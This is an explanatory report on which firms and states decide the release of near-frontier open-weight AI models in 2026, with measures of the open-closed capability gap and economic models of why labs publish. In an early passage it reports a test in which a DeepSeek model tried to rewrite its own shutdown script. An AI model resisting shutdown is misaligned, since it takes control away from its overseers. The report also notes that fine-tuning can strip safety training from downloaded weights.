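# Pivotal firms and states in the release of near-frontier AI weights

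## What it means to publish a model's weights, and who can do it

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. These numbers are set by training, in which a program feeds the model a huge amount of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly in a way that would have improved the prediction. The weights contain whatever the model has learned, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, study it and change it.

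An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most such models are small, and few people outside the field notice them. A handful trail the strongest publicly available models by about a year or less. A few companies, along with the governments that can pressure them, decide whether to publish models that capable.

Most people use AI through hosted access. The weights stay on the developer's servers, which receive the user's request and send back only the answer. The developer can monitor the traffic, put filters around the model, ban a customer or take the model offline. It has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded and runs independently. A hospital can therefore use the model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and anyone else can also use it without being observed by the developer.

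The Chinese lab DeepSeek offers its models through an online service and as downloads, and it now decides on each release separately. Under a policy of 3 December 2026, a model cleared for the online service does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek must also test any candidate for download with the service's safeguards switched off because, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, downstream users could run it that way. ChinaTechNews also reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model about a week before the policy. Without the provider's guardrails, which do not come with a download, the model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40%, compared with 12% when they were on.

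### Why a release is final

Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A developer can delete its own copy from Hugging Face, the website where most labs post their models, but by then other people have the file and can pass it on indefinitely.

The safeguards inside the model are no more durable. A lab can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training only adjusts the weights, and the new owner can adjust them again. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, which Özcan and colleagues say takes minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task, and standard tests often did not detect the damage.

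A lab that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but once it has published them, it cannot reverse that decision and can only choose differently for its next model.

### Open weights, open source, and what licences forbid

News reports often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. Lambert (2026), who builds open models himself, gives the usual distinction in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture. Open weights means that anyone can download and run the trained model, while open source means that the training data and code are also published, so that others can replicate the work. Some groups publish everything, such as the American institute Ai2 with its Olmo models, and Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of its training data. This much disclosure is unusual among well-known releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source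 AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases against the formal definition of open-source AI and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

People who download the weights can use and modify the model for as long as they like. Without the training recipe, though, they cannot rebuild it from scratch, let alone produce its successor, so they depend on the lab for the next generation.

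Weights also come with a licence. The permissive kind, such as MIT (which DeepSeek uses) or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, modify and sell the model so long as they keep the notice. Custom licences add conditions, and Lambert is blunt that these are not open-source licences. His examples mostly concern money:

- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model, once they pass a $20 million threshold.
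- MiniMax's M3 sets its threshold at $20 million a year.
- Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion.

Some labs also ask for credit. In 2025, Moonshot added a clause to its K2 licence requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Lambert says branding clauses in general "largely have never stuck".

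Custom terms were still the exception in mid-2026. More than 80% of Chinese open models above 20 billion parameters carried fairly permissive licences, according to a Hugging Face count in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体. But custom terms may be becoming more common. Brand and Lambert (2026) remark in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, their newsletter on new releases, that licences seem to be getting "more bespoke and exclusionary".

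Licence terms do little to prevent misuse, because they work on companies that have lawyers and revenue to lose. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to argue that technical access to the weights matters more than the legal terms.

### One release from start to finish: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). At first, customers could use the model only through Moonshot's website, apps and programming interface. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 27 July and said the company was working with hosting partners and software maintainers to make the rollout reliable. It also acknowledged that K3 trailed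 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third overall, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

In the eleven days before release, Moonshot could still have backed out with some embarrassment. On 27 July it published the weights, which let developers download, fine-tune and deploy the model (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

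Running K3 takes many accelerators, the chips that data centres use for AI. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, so the file is already heavily compressed. An Nvidia H200, a common accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Twelve of them would barely hold the weights, with little room left for the text the model is working on, which can run to a million tokens, or word fragments. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators.

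K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, whose network contains 896 specialised blocks but uses only 16 of them for any one token. This greatly reduces the amount of calculation but saves no memory, because the next token may need a different 16, so the whole model has to stay loaded.

Anyone with a big enough disk can therefore download K3, but fewer can run it as Moonshot intends. Cloud companies, well-funded laboratories, large firms and governments can, and so can a criminal group that can rent the machines. Consistent with this, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those below one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to the Chinese technology desk 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Downloads are a crude measure of use, though, since one cloud company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

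Those millions must again rely on hosted access, but the host need not be Moonshot. Several companies can offer the same model, each with its own filters or with none, and none of them can withdraw it alone. The hardware barrier also weakens over time, because better compression tools let large models run on local machines sooner than before. It is a real obstacle for a lone amateur in the first months, but it does little to stop anyone with a budget.

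Moonshot repeated the sequence in the autumn. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and it promised the weights by 4 November. They were out by the 5th, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This time Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Filters on a lab's server don't apply to a downloaded model, so a lab that wants the model to be worse at hacking has to change the weights themselves. A user with the right data could still try to teach the skill back.

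### Who can publish, as of December 2026

The strongest models overall are closed. By Mozilla's tally, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September, and open models held the next four. The best open models are Chinese, and they reach similar scores two to five months after the closed leaders, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

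New weights came out almost weekly between October and December. On 20 October, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open model in the Artificial Analysis ranking that Brand and Lambert cite. Three days later, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. France's Mistral followed with a trillion-parameter model, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). On 4 December, TechNode reported an open Qwen4 model from Alibaba and a new flagship, M4, from MiniMax. In the United States, Meta had returned to open weights in August with the small Muse Glimmer models and a plan to open Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* keeps a running catalogue that includes less publicized releases.

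| Country | Lab | Recent open-weight model | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters | November 2026 | TechNode |
| China | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | By 20 October 2026 | Brand and Lambert |
| China | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017, 552 billion | October 2026 | Brand and Lambert |
| China | Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.3 | August or September 2026 | Interconnects |
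| China | Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 35 billion | December 2026 | TechNode |
| China | MiniMax | M3 | By October 2026 | Lambert |
| United States | Reflection | Beam 1.0, 501 billion | October 2026 | Brand and Lambert |
| United States | Nvidia | Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120 billion | By 20 October 2026 | Brand and Lambert |
| United States | Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling-2-Mini | Autumn 2026 | 凤凰网科技 |
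| United States | Meta | Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Fortune |
| United States | Google | Gemma 4 | By October 2026 | Lambert |
| United States | OpenAI | gpt-oss | August 2025 | Lambert |
| France | Mistral | Large 4, 1 trillion | October 2026 | Stanciuc |
| United Arab Emirates | Institute of Foundation Models | K2-Horizon, 375 billion | September 2026 | Interconnects |

Not every model in this table is near the frontier. Meta designed Muse Glimmer for laptops, and the Qwen4 model is also small, although Xinhua reported that Alibaba promised in July to release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. K2-Horizon scores 37.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 48.6 for GLM-5.3.

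A long list of releases can also come from only a few independent suppliers. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for other hardware, according to 腾讯科技. Original American models stayed below 130 billion parameters in five of those seven months. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 561 billion, and Thinking Machines' first Inkling, at 952 billion. Beam has since added another large original American model, which Brand and Lambert call the strongest American model under a permissive licence. But if the Chinese labs stopped publishing, much of the apparent American supply would lose the models it is built on.

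The table also omits Anthropic, and it includes OpenAI and Google only with models well below their best. These companies have the strongest weights in the world and could publish them in an afternoon, which would move the open frontier further than any other firm in the table could. Their decision not to publish shapes what the public can download just as much as Moonshot's decision to publish does.

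That leaves perhaps fifteen organisations whose choice could matter, most of them in two countries, and fewer still at the very top. Industry-wide statistics are a poor guide to a group this small. One lab's change of mind may set the open frontier back by months, or make no difference because a rival publishes something just as good the following week. Several labs may also move together if one government tells them to. One danger is that a single firm releases what nearly all the others would have held back, and another is that a few firms withdraw and leave the users of open models with nothing new. Modelling decisions that rest with so few organisations starts with how to tell whether any one of them makes a difference.

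## When one decision changes what is publicly available

A lab's decision to publish changes what people can download only if nobody else has published something as good. Weaker models remain available, but a user who wants the most capable one needs only the best. The open frontier is therefore a maximum, the capability of the best model that anyone has released. A lab's contribution is that maximum minus what it would be without the lab:

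contribution of lab X = (best of all open models) − (best of all open models except X's)

A lab is pivotal if the difference is above zero. The same subtraction works for a government, except that it removes every lab the government could close.

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers usually express it in time. They find when a closed model first reached the open model's score and count the months since then. An open model five months behind can do what the best closed model could do five months ago. A lab's contribution is then how many months the gap would grow without that lab.

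### A worked example

Suppose labs A, B, C and D have published models that stand 5, 7, 8 and 14 months behind the closed frontier.

| Labs that withhold | Best open model left | Gap in months | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A's | 5 | 0 |
| A | B's | 7 | 2 |
| B alone, or C alone | A's | 5 | 0 |
| A and B | C's | 8 | 3 |
| A, B and C | D's | 14 | 9 |

If Lab A alone withheld its model, public availability would fall back two months. If only B, C or D withheld its model, nothing would change, because A's would still be available. The four individual contributions add up to two months, yet a government that controls A, B and C could cause a nine-month setback, because B's and C's models matter once A's is gone.

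Checking labs one at a time can badly understate how fragile the supply is, especially when labs are tied. If two labs are both 5 months behind the frontier and the next is 14 months behind, neither is pivotal alone, but if both stopped releasing weights, the best publicly available model would be 14 months behind. It makes more sense to consider the removal of whole groups that could plausibly stop together, such as labs that share a government, a chip supplier or a base model.

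If each lab stays the same distance behind the frontier, the increase in the gap is also the delay in public availability. A capability that closed models reach today becomes downloadable in five months if A publishes, and in seven if it doesn't. Labs release models at intervals, so a single refusal may delay availability by a few weeks or half a year, depending on when the next lab is ready. The calculation also assumes that the other labs don't react. If B would rush out a better model on hearing that A had withdrawn, A's contribution is smaller than the figure in the table, and estimating it requires probabilities of release.

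### Best-shot goods

Economists have studied this kind of maximum for decades. They call something a public good if everyone can use it once it exists, whether or not it does any good. In textbook theory, the amount available is the sum of what each person provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared that sum with two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest individual contribution, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest.

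People tend to provide too little of any public good, because they benefit from what others provide. Hirshleifer showed that this problem is milder under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets what everyone gets, because anyone who contributes less than the others also reduces their own benefit. The problem is worse under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts, because once someone else has contributed more than you would have, you have no reason to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory on people who contributed in turn in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

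The prediction applies only partly to AI labs. Hirshleifer's contributors care about the total, while a lab may publish for commercial reasons even when its model does not advance the open frontier. The prediction applies better to a government or charity considering funding an open model. If that model turns out second best, the sponsor has not advanced the frontier but has paid for a backup, which can be worth a lot, as the example shows.

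Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation, by contrast, requires every capable lab to hold back. If A publishes, restraint by B and C achieves nothing. Restraint therefore follows the weakest-link rule, because public access depends on the least restrained capable lab.

### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most detailed public test of models' hacking ability. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten or more years of security experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier, in February.

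AISI also put the models into a simulated company network of about 20 machines and counted how many of the 32 steps in an attack they completed on their own. It estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of the lag is therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

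AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was thus four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. Because a model's lag can vary by capability, the pivotal lab can too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore counts a substitute as adequate only for a specified capability, since a model may be able to replace another at finding software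 flaws but not at breaking into a network.

The research group Epoch AI measures general capability by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. On this index, the best open model lagged the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To test significance, it repeatedly drew random samples of its benchmark results and recalculated the scores, and it counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

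Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. So the gap seems to have narrowed in hacking while widening slightly overall. Extrapolating from these trends is risky. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in one popular index and found that the gap would vanish around 3 December 2026, but the average gap over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

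*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 93 days as of 3 December. Raschka compared models on a scale that stays constant over time and dated each score by the first public closed model to match it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368 by then.

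The lag was only 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because nobody published a better open model, so any such figure needs a date. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported a longer lag than AISI's four months on short tasks, but he was measuring GLM-5.3 in October, two months after Z.ai announced it.

### What the benchmarks miss

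Labs can train their models towards public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models roughly four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Epoch thinks its own estimate of the gap is too low for the same reason. It adds that closed labs sometimes keep their best models private, so public rankings leave them out.

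A general index also averages over large differences between tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla cites a test of finding several facts planted in a million-token text, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. K3.1 Pro's position also varies widely between rankings. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that at its October launch it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On Agent Arena, which scores models on how people's real working sessions go, it came 13th, though it was still the top open model, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

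Averages can also hide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build complete, working cyberattacks by itself. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have a stake in how dangerous the model appears. But on Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 scores 160 and Mythos Preview 165, which would have suggested that open models had not quite reached that level. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the index's scores rest on only a few tests.

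Measuring the gap in months can also mislead because progress is uneven. If the frontier has just jumped, an open model can be only a few months behind and still score far below the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The leading closed model then scored 60. Old benchmarks make comparisons over long periods even harder. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set cannot fairly measure models from several generations.

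### Who was pivotal in 2026

With these reservations, the published scores allow a rough estimate of Moonshot's contribution. On Epoch's index at the end of February 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 led the open models with 148.2 points, and Z.ai's GLM-5 followed with 146.6. Closed models first passed K2.5's score in August 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, and GLM-5's in April 2025, with OpenAI's o3. Without K2.5, the best open model would therefore have been almost four months further behind closed models on this index.

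However, the two open models are only 1.6 points apart, and Epoch's margin of error for each spans at least nine points, so Moonshot may have added nothing to the capability of publicly available models. The four months appear because closed models' scores rise in steps, and K2.5 happened to score just above one. Removing Z.ai as well would have made no further difference, because DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5.

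On AISI's short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from early February. V4-Pro, the only other open model in the July report, matched one from late November. If no third open model fell between them, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 put the open frontier almost two and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

If no Chinese lab had released any weights, open models would have trailed closed ones by at most 177 days on 3 December instead of 93, an increase of no more than 84 days. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. It scored 323, a level that closed models had reached 177 days before the comparison.

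The loss from Moonshot's withdrawal alone would have been at most that large, and possibly smaller, because Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would still have been available. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro had overtaken both models.

Ergo contributes nothing by the single-lab measure, because K3.1 Pro is stronger, but it keeps the joint loss below three months. That will last only if Amazon keeps publishing models at about the same distance from the frontier.

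### The most capable model and the most used one

A lab can lead in usage without adding anything to the open frontier. DeepSeek became the most requested provider on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, on 3 August 2026. Google had held first place for 51 weeks, according to Mozilla. Yet Moonshot's K3, released a week earlier, ranked higher on capability. Across August, eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models by volume of text had open weights, and Chinese labs built seven of those. These figures cover only OpenRouter traffic, so they exclude everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

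Very small models make up most downloads, so a lab could dominate the download charts without publishing anything near the frontier.

A developer's share of use measures how much disruption would follow if it stopped publishing weights. If DeepSeek stopped, a great many people would lose their next upgrade and have to test and adopt another model, even if one of equal quality already existed. Developers who make derivatives, which are models adapted from someone else's weights, would also be affected. They, including many American developers, would need a new starting point for their next generation of models.

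The best open model a user can run depends on their hardware. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores twenty-three below. Users with different hardware therefore have different open frontiers, each with its own pivotal labs. A company that publishes only small models may matter a great deal to a clinic with one computer but little to a government with a data centre.

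### How long existing copies keep their value

If every lab stopped publishing weights tomorrow, everyone would keep the models they already had. A program that sorts invoices or translates letters with K3.1 Pro would work as well as before, but the model would fall further behind the frontier. K3.1 Pro would go from 93 days behind on 3 December to a full year behind by the start of September 2027, losing a day each day. By the usual definition, it would then no longer be near the frontier.

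How much that matters depends on the task. It matters little to someone whose work the model already does well, but more to a company whose rivals use newer models. In computer security, an old model's value depends on what the other side does. Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Copies of GLM-5.3 will keep that ability whatever Z.ai does next, and will become less useful to attackers only if software makers deliver fixes faster.

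A halt in weight releases would affect small models more than large ones. Epoch found in 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. They catch up because developers keep releasing new small models, so most of this progress would stop if the releases did.

Developers can also improve existing weights, so Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes too far in saying that people who download a model can use it "but not improve upon it". Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot likewise made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, with some changes to its internal design. On Raschka's scale, K3 matched what closed models could do in late April, and K3.1 Pro matched what they could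 do at the start of September. Moonshot covered those four months of progress in the 100 days between the two releases, without building a new base model.

Both companies were improving their own models, using their own training data and many chips. A hobbyist could not do the same with a downloaded copy, but a cloud company or a government might. After a general halt, the best private versions of today's open weights could keep improving for some time, but the public would see the improvements only if someone chose to publish them.

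## Why a company gives its model away, and when that stops paying

A lab that publishes its weights gives away its most expensive asset. Anyone can download them and sell access without having paid for the computing, data or salaries that produced them. The obvious way to recover those costs is to keep the model closed, so that users must pay the lab for both the model and the machines that run it. MIT Sloan says that with so few suppliers, high markups are almost inevitable.

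Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral publish anyway, and all three are in business to make money.

### What a lab gets in return

A free product can help sell a paid one. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom uses the example of a software firm that gives away a program to increase demand for its consulting and technical support, which it is well placed to provide because it wrote the program. In AI, the paid product is often computing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen models and charges companies that would rather have Alibaba Cloud run them.

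*Open (?) AI* (Leisten, 2025), summarised in *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), formalises this idea. One kind of founder sells access to a closed model and its applications. Another gives the model away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting or partnerships with large companies. Opening the model can be the better choice if the service is profitable enough and outside developers increase demand for it by building applications on the free model.

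This seems to favour big companies. One practitioner interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) thought start-ups were unlikely to publish because "for small companies, the model itself is all they have". Yet Moonshot, a start-up, publishes its best models. Their size may be part of the reason. K3 needs so much hardware that most customers will rent access to it, and Moonshot can sell that access. Moonshot was the only seller until it released the weights. After that, any cloud company could offer K3 without having to recover training costs, which is presumably why Moonshot's licence requires the larger ones to negotiate a separate agreement.

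A free model also limits what rivals can charge. Suppose that, after paying for computing, a customer gets $100 of value a month from the best closed model and $70 from the best open one. The closed lab can add a markup of at most $30 before the customer switches. A company that earns its money elsewhere can therefore hurt a competitor that sells only access, at little cost to itself. But this works only if the new model is better than the best open one already available. Another free model worth $65 would leave the limit at $30. There is some evidence that customers do switch. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace in which the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and capabilities.

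Outsiders may also improve the model. By August 2026 they had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen models, according to a Hugging Face count cited by Xu and colleagues. Alibaba can see which adaptations work and use the best ideas in its next version. ProMarket reports that when a company joined an open-source AI project, contributions from outsiders rose and stayed higher over the following year. Those were collaborative projects, though, and outsiders can't send a lab corrections to its weights as they can to a program's code. Riehle, who writes about the open-source industry, doubts that companies releasing only weights will attract the commercial community that makes open-source software such an effective weapon.

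Openness also helps a company hire. Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation. He added that the most capable young researchers have the most to gain. He was writing about papers and code, but a model that anyone can test is also good evidence of its makers' skill.

Finally, a lab may hope to set a standard. If developers build their tools around one family of models, they have a reason to stay with it. *Open sourcing AI*, an article in a law journal, describes permissive licences as a way to win mass adoption. *Open (for Business)* (2023) is more hostile, arguing that powerful companies use openness to entrench their dominance and benefit from contributors' unpaid labour.

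### The risk of helping a competitor

Openness attracts customers but can also make it easier for them to leave. Xu and colleagues model a lab that chooses a licence fee and a degree of openness, a firm that adapts the lab's model for an application, and a rival lab that arrives later. Published tools and settings make the adaptation cheaper, and the firm can reuse some of them if it moves to the rival. But the firm also learns the quirks of the first lab's model by using it, and would lose much of that experience by switching.

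The best policy depends on how much the experience is worth:

- If it is worth little, the lab cannot keep the customer. It opens fully, charges a high fee and takes what it can before the customer leaves, a strategy that Xu and colleagues call Harvest.
- If it is worth more, the lab keeps the fee high but withholds information that would make switching easier (Defend).
- If it is worth a great deal, the lab cuts the fee and opens up again, though not completely, because heavy use now will tie the customer to its model later (Dominate).

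So a lab may stop giving its model away because it has begun to think it can keep its customers. This explanation applies only loosely to downloadable weights, however, because Xu and colleagues also count documentation and tools as openness, and because a lab that publishes under the MIT licence can charge for services but not for the model.

### A race in which only the lead counts

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, leave prices out and treat AI development as a race. Each lab decides whether to open its model, and all it cares about is how far it is ahead of its best rival. For any lab i and any rival j:

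- dᵢ is the lab's position if nobody opens, meaning its starting point plus the scientific progress it makes internally.
- δᵢ is what the lab gains by opening its own model. This includes outside improvements and bug fixes, and a better reputation that helps it recruit.
- Δᵢⱼ is what rival j gains when lab i opens, because j can study the model and build on it.
- aᵢ is 1 if the lab opens and 0 if it stays closed.

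A lab's final position, μᵢ, is its own position, plus its gain if it opens, plus whatever it learns from other labs that open:

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ (summed over all other labs j)

Its payoff, uᵢ, is its lead over the best of the others, which is negative for every lab behind the leader:

uᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ (the highest position among all other labs j)

Mladenovic and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no lab can do better by changing only its own. Suppose every lab is closed. Lab i's payoff is then dᵢ − max dⱼ. If it alone opens, its payoff becomes dᵢ + δᵢ − max(dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ). Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which the lab does better by opening:

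δᵢ > max(dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ) − max dⱼ

The left side is the lab's gain, and the right side is how far the best rival position rises. If the two are equal, the lab is indifferent. Mladenovic and colleagues include that case in their condition.

Suppose three labs, the leader, the runner-up and the challenger, are at positions 10, 9 and 6. If the challenger releases its weights, it gains 1 and the leader gains 0.4. We assume for now that the runner-up learns too little to overtake the leader. Releasing the weights cuts the challenger's gap to the leader from 4 to 3.4, so the challenger releases them.

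Later, the challenger has reached 9.8 and the leader is still at 10. The challenger's work is now good enough for the leader to gain 1.2 from it. Opening would still bring the challenger 1, but would leave it 0.4 behind instead of 0.2, so it closes.

| Challenger's choice | Challenger's position | Leader's position | Challenger's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, closed | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Early, open | 7 | 10.4 | −3.4 |
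| Late, closed | 9.8 | 10 | −0.2 |
| Late, open | 10.8 | 11.2 | −0.4 |

This result would change if the runner-up gained 2.5 from the challenger's early release. The runner-up would then rise to 11.5 and become the best rival. The challenger, at 7, would be 4.5 behind and would have done better to stay closed. A lab therefore has to consider every competitor that its model could put in first place.

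### Why the labs behind open first

Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that weaker labs have more reason to release their weights. A leading lab probably learns little from a weaker lab's model, while the weaker lab still gets outside help and attention from releasing it.

This conclusion depends on an assumption about the gains, because the lab's own position, dᵢ, does not appear in the condition. In the example, the challenger closes because the leader's potential gain has risen from 0.4 to 1.2. It would also have closed at position 6 if its model had contained a trick worth 1.2 to the leader. Distance is still a reasonable guide, since a lab far behind has mostly rediscovered what the leader already knows, but a small lab with one original idea may have more reason to close its model than a larger lab with none.

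Openness also doesn't spread from lab to lab in this model, at least while everyone's best rival stays the same. If another lab opens, it shifts everyone's position by fixed amounts and leaves the comparison between δᵢ and Δᵢⱼ as it was. A lab opens whatever the others do if its own gain is larger than what any rival would get from its model. It stays closed if its gain is smaller than what every rival would get. (The paper prints this result with the subscripts of Δ apparently swapped.)

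The laggard result fits the record fairly well, since the labs with the strongest models keep them closed and the best open models come from labs a few months behind. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 even though it ranked third in the world. This may be because Anthropic and OpenAI had little to learn from K3. Mladenovic and colleagues do not estimate any of the gains, though, and if one can choose the gains freely, their model can explain almost any release after the fact.

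### Publishing only part of a model

A lab can publish its weights and keep the training recipe private. Mladenovic and colleagues treat open weights as a partial release, so they also let aᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, with gains that grow in proportion to aᵢ.

In the earlier example, the challenger starts at 6, which is 4 behind the leader. If a full release brought the runner-up 2.4, the challenger would reach 7 and the runner-up 11.4, widening the challenger's gap to 4.4. A half release would bring the challenger to 6.5 and both the leader and the runner-up to 10.2, narrowing the gap to 3.7. Beyond that point, the runner-up is the best rival and gains faster than the challenger does, so halfway is the best choice. If the challenger had to publish everything or nothing, it would publish nothing.

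Xu and colleagues reach a related result through prices. In their model, requiring full openness can make it so easy for customers to switch that the lab stops trying to keep them and raises its fee. The higher fee can reduce adaptation of the lab's AI model even though the AI model is more open.

Mladenovic and colleagues prove that when labs can choose any degree of openness, their race always has at least one equilibrium in which each lab settles on a definite choice. When the choice is all-or-nothing, it is NP-hard to determine whether an equilibrium exists in which any lab opens, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. This hardly matters in practice, because a computer can almost instantly check all 32,768 combinations of open and closed for fifteen labs. It is far more difficult to find out what the labs would gain.

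### Estimates from real releases

According to Jamison and Yu, Habibi (2025) found evidence that labs have less incentive to publish a model as its quality approaches the frontier. If so, labs are least willing to publish the models that would do most to advance the open frontier.

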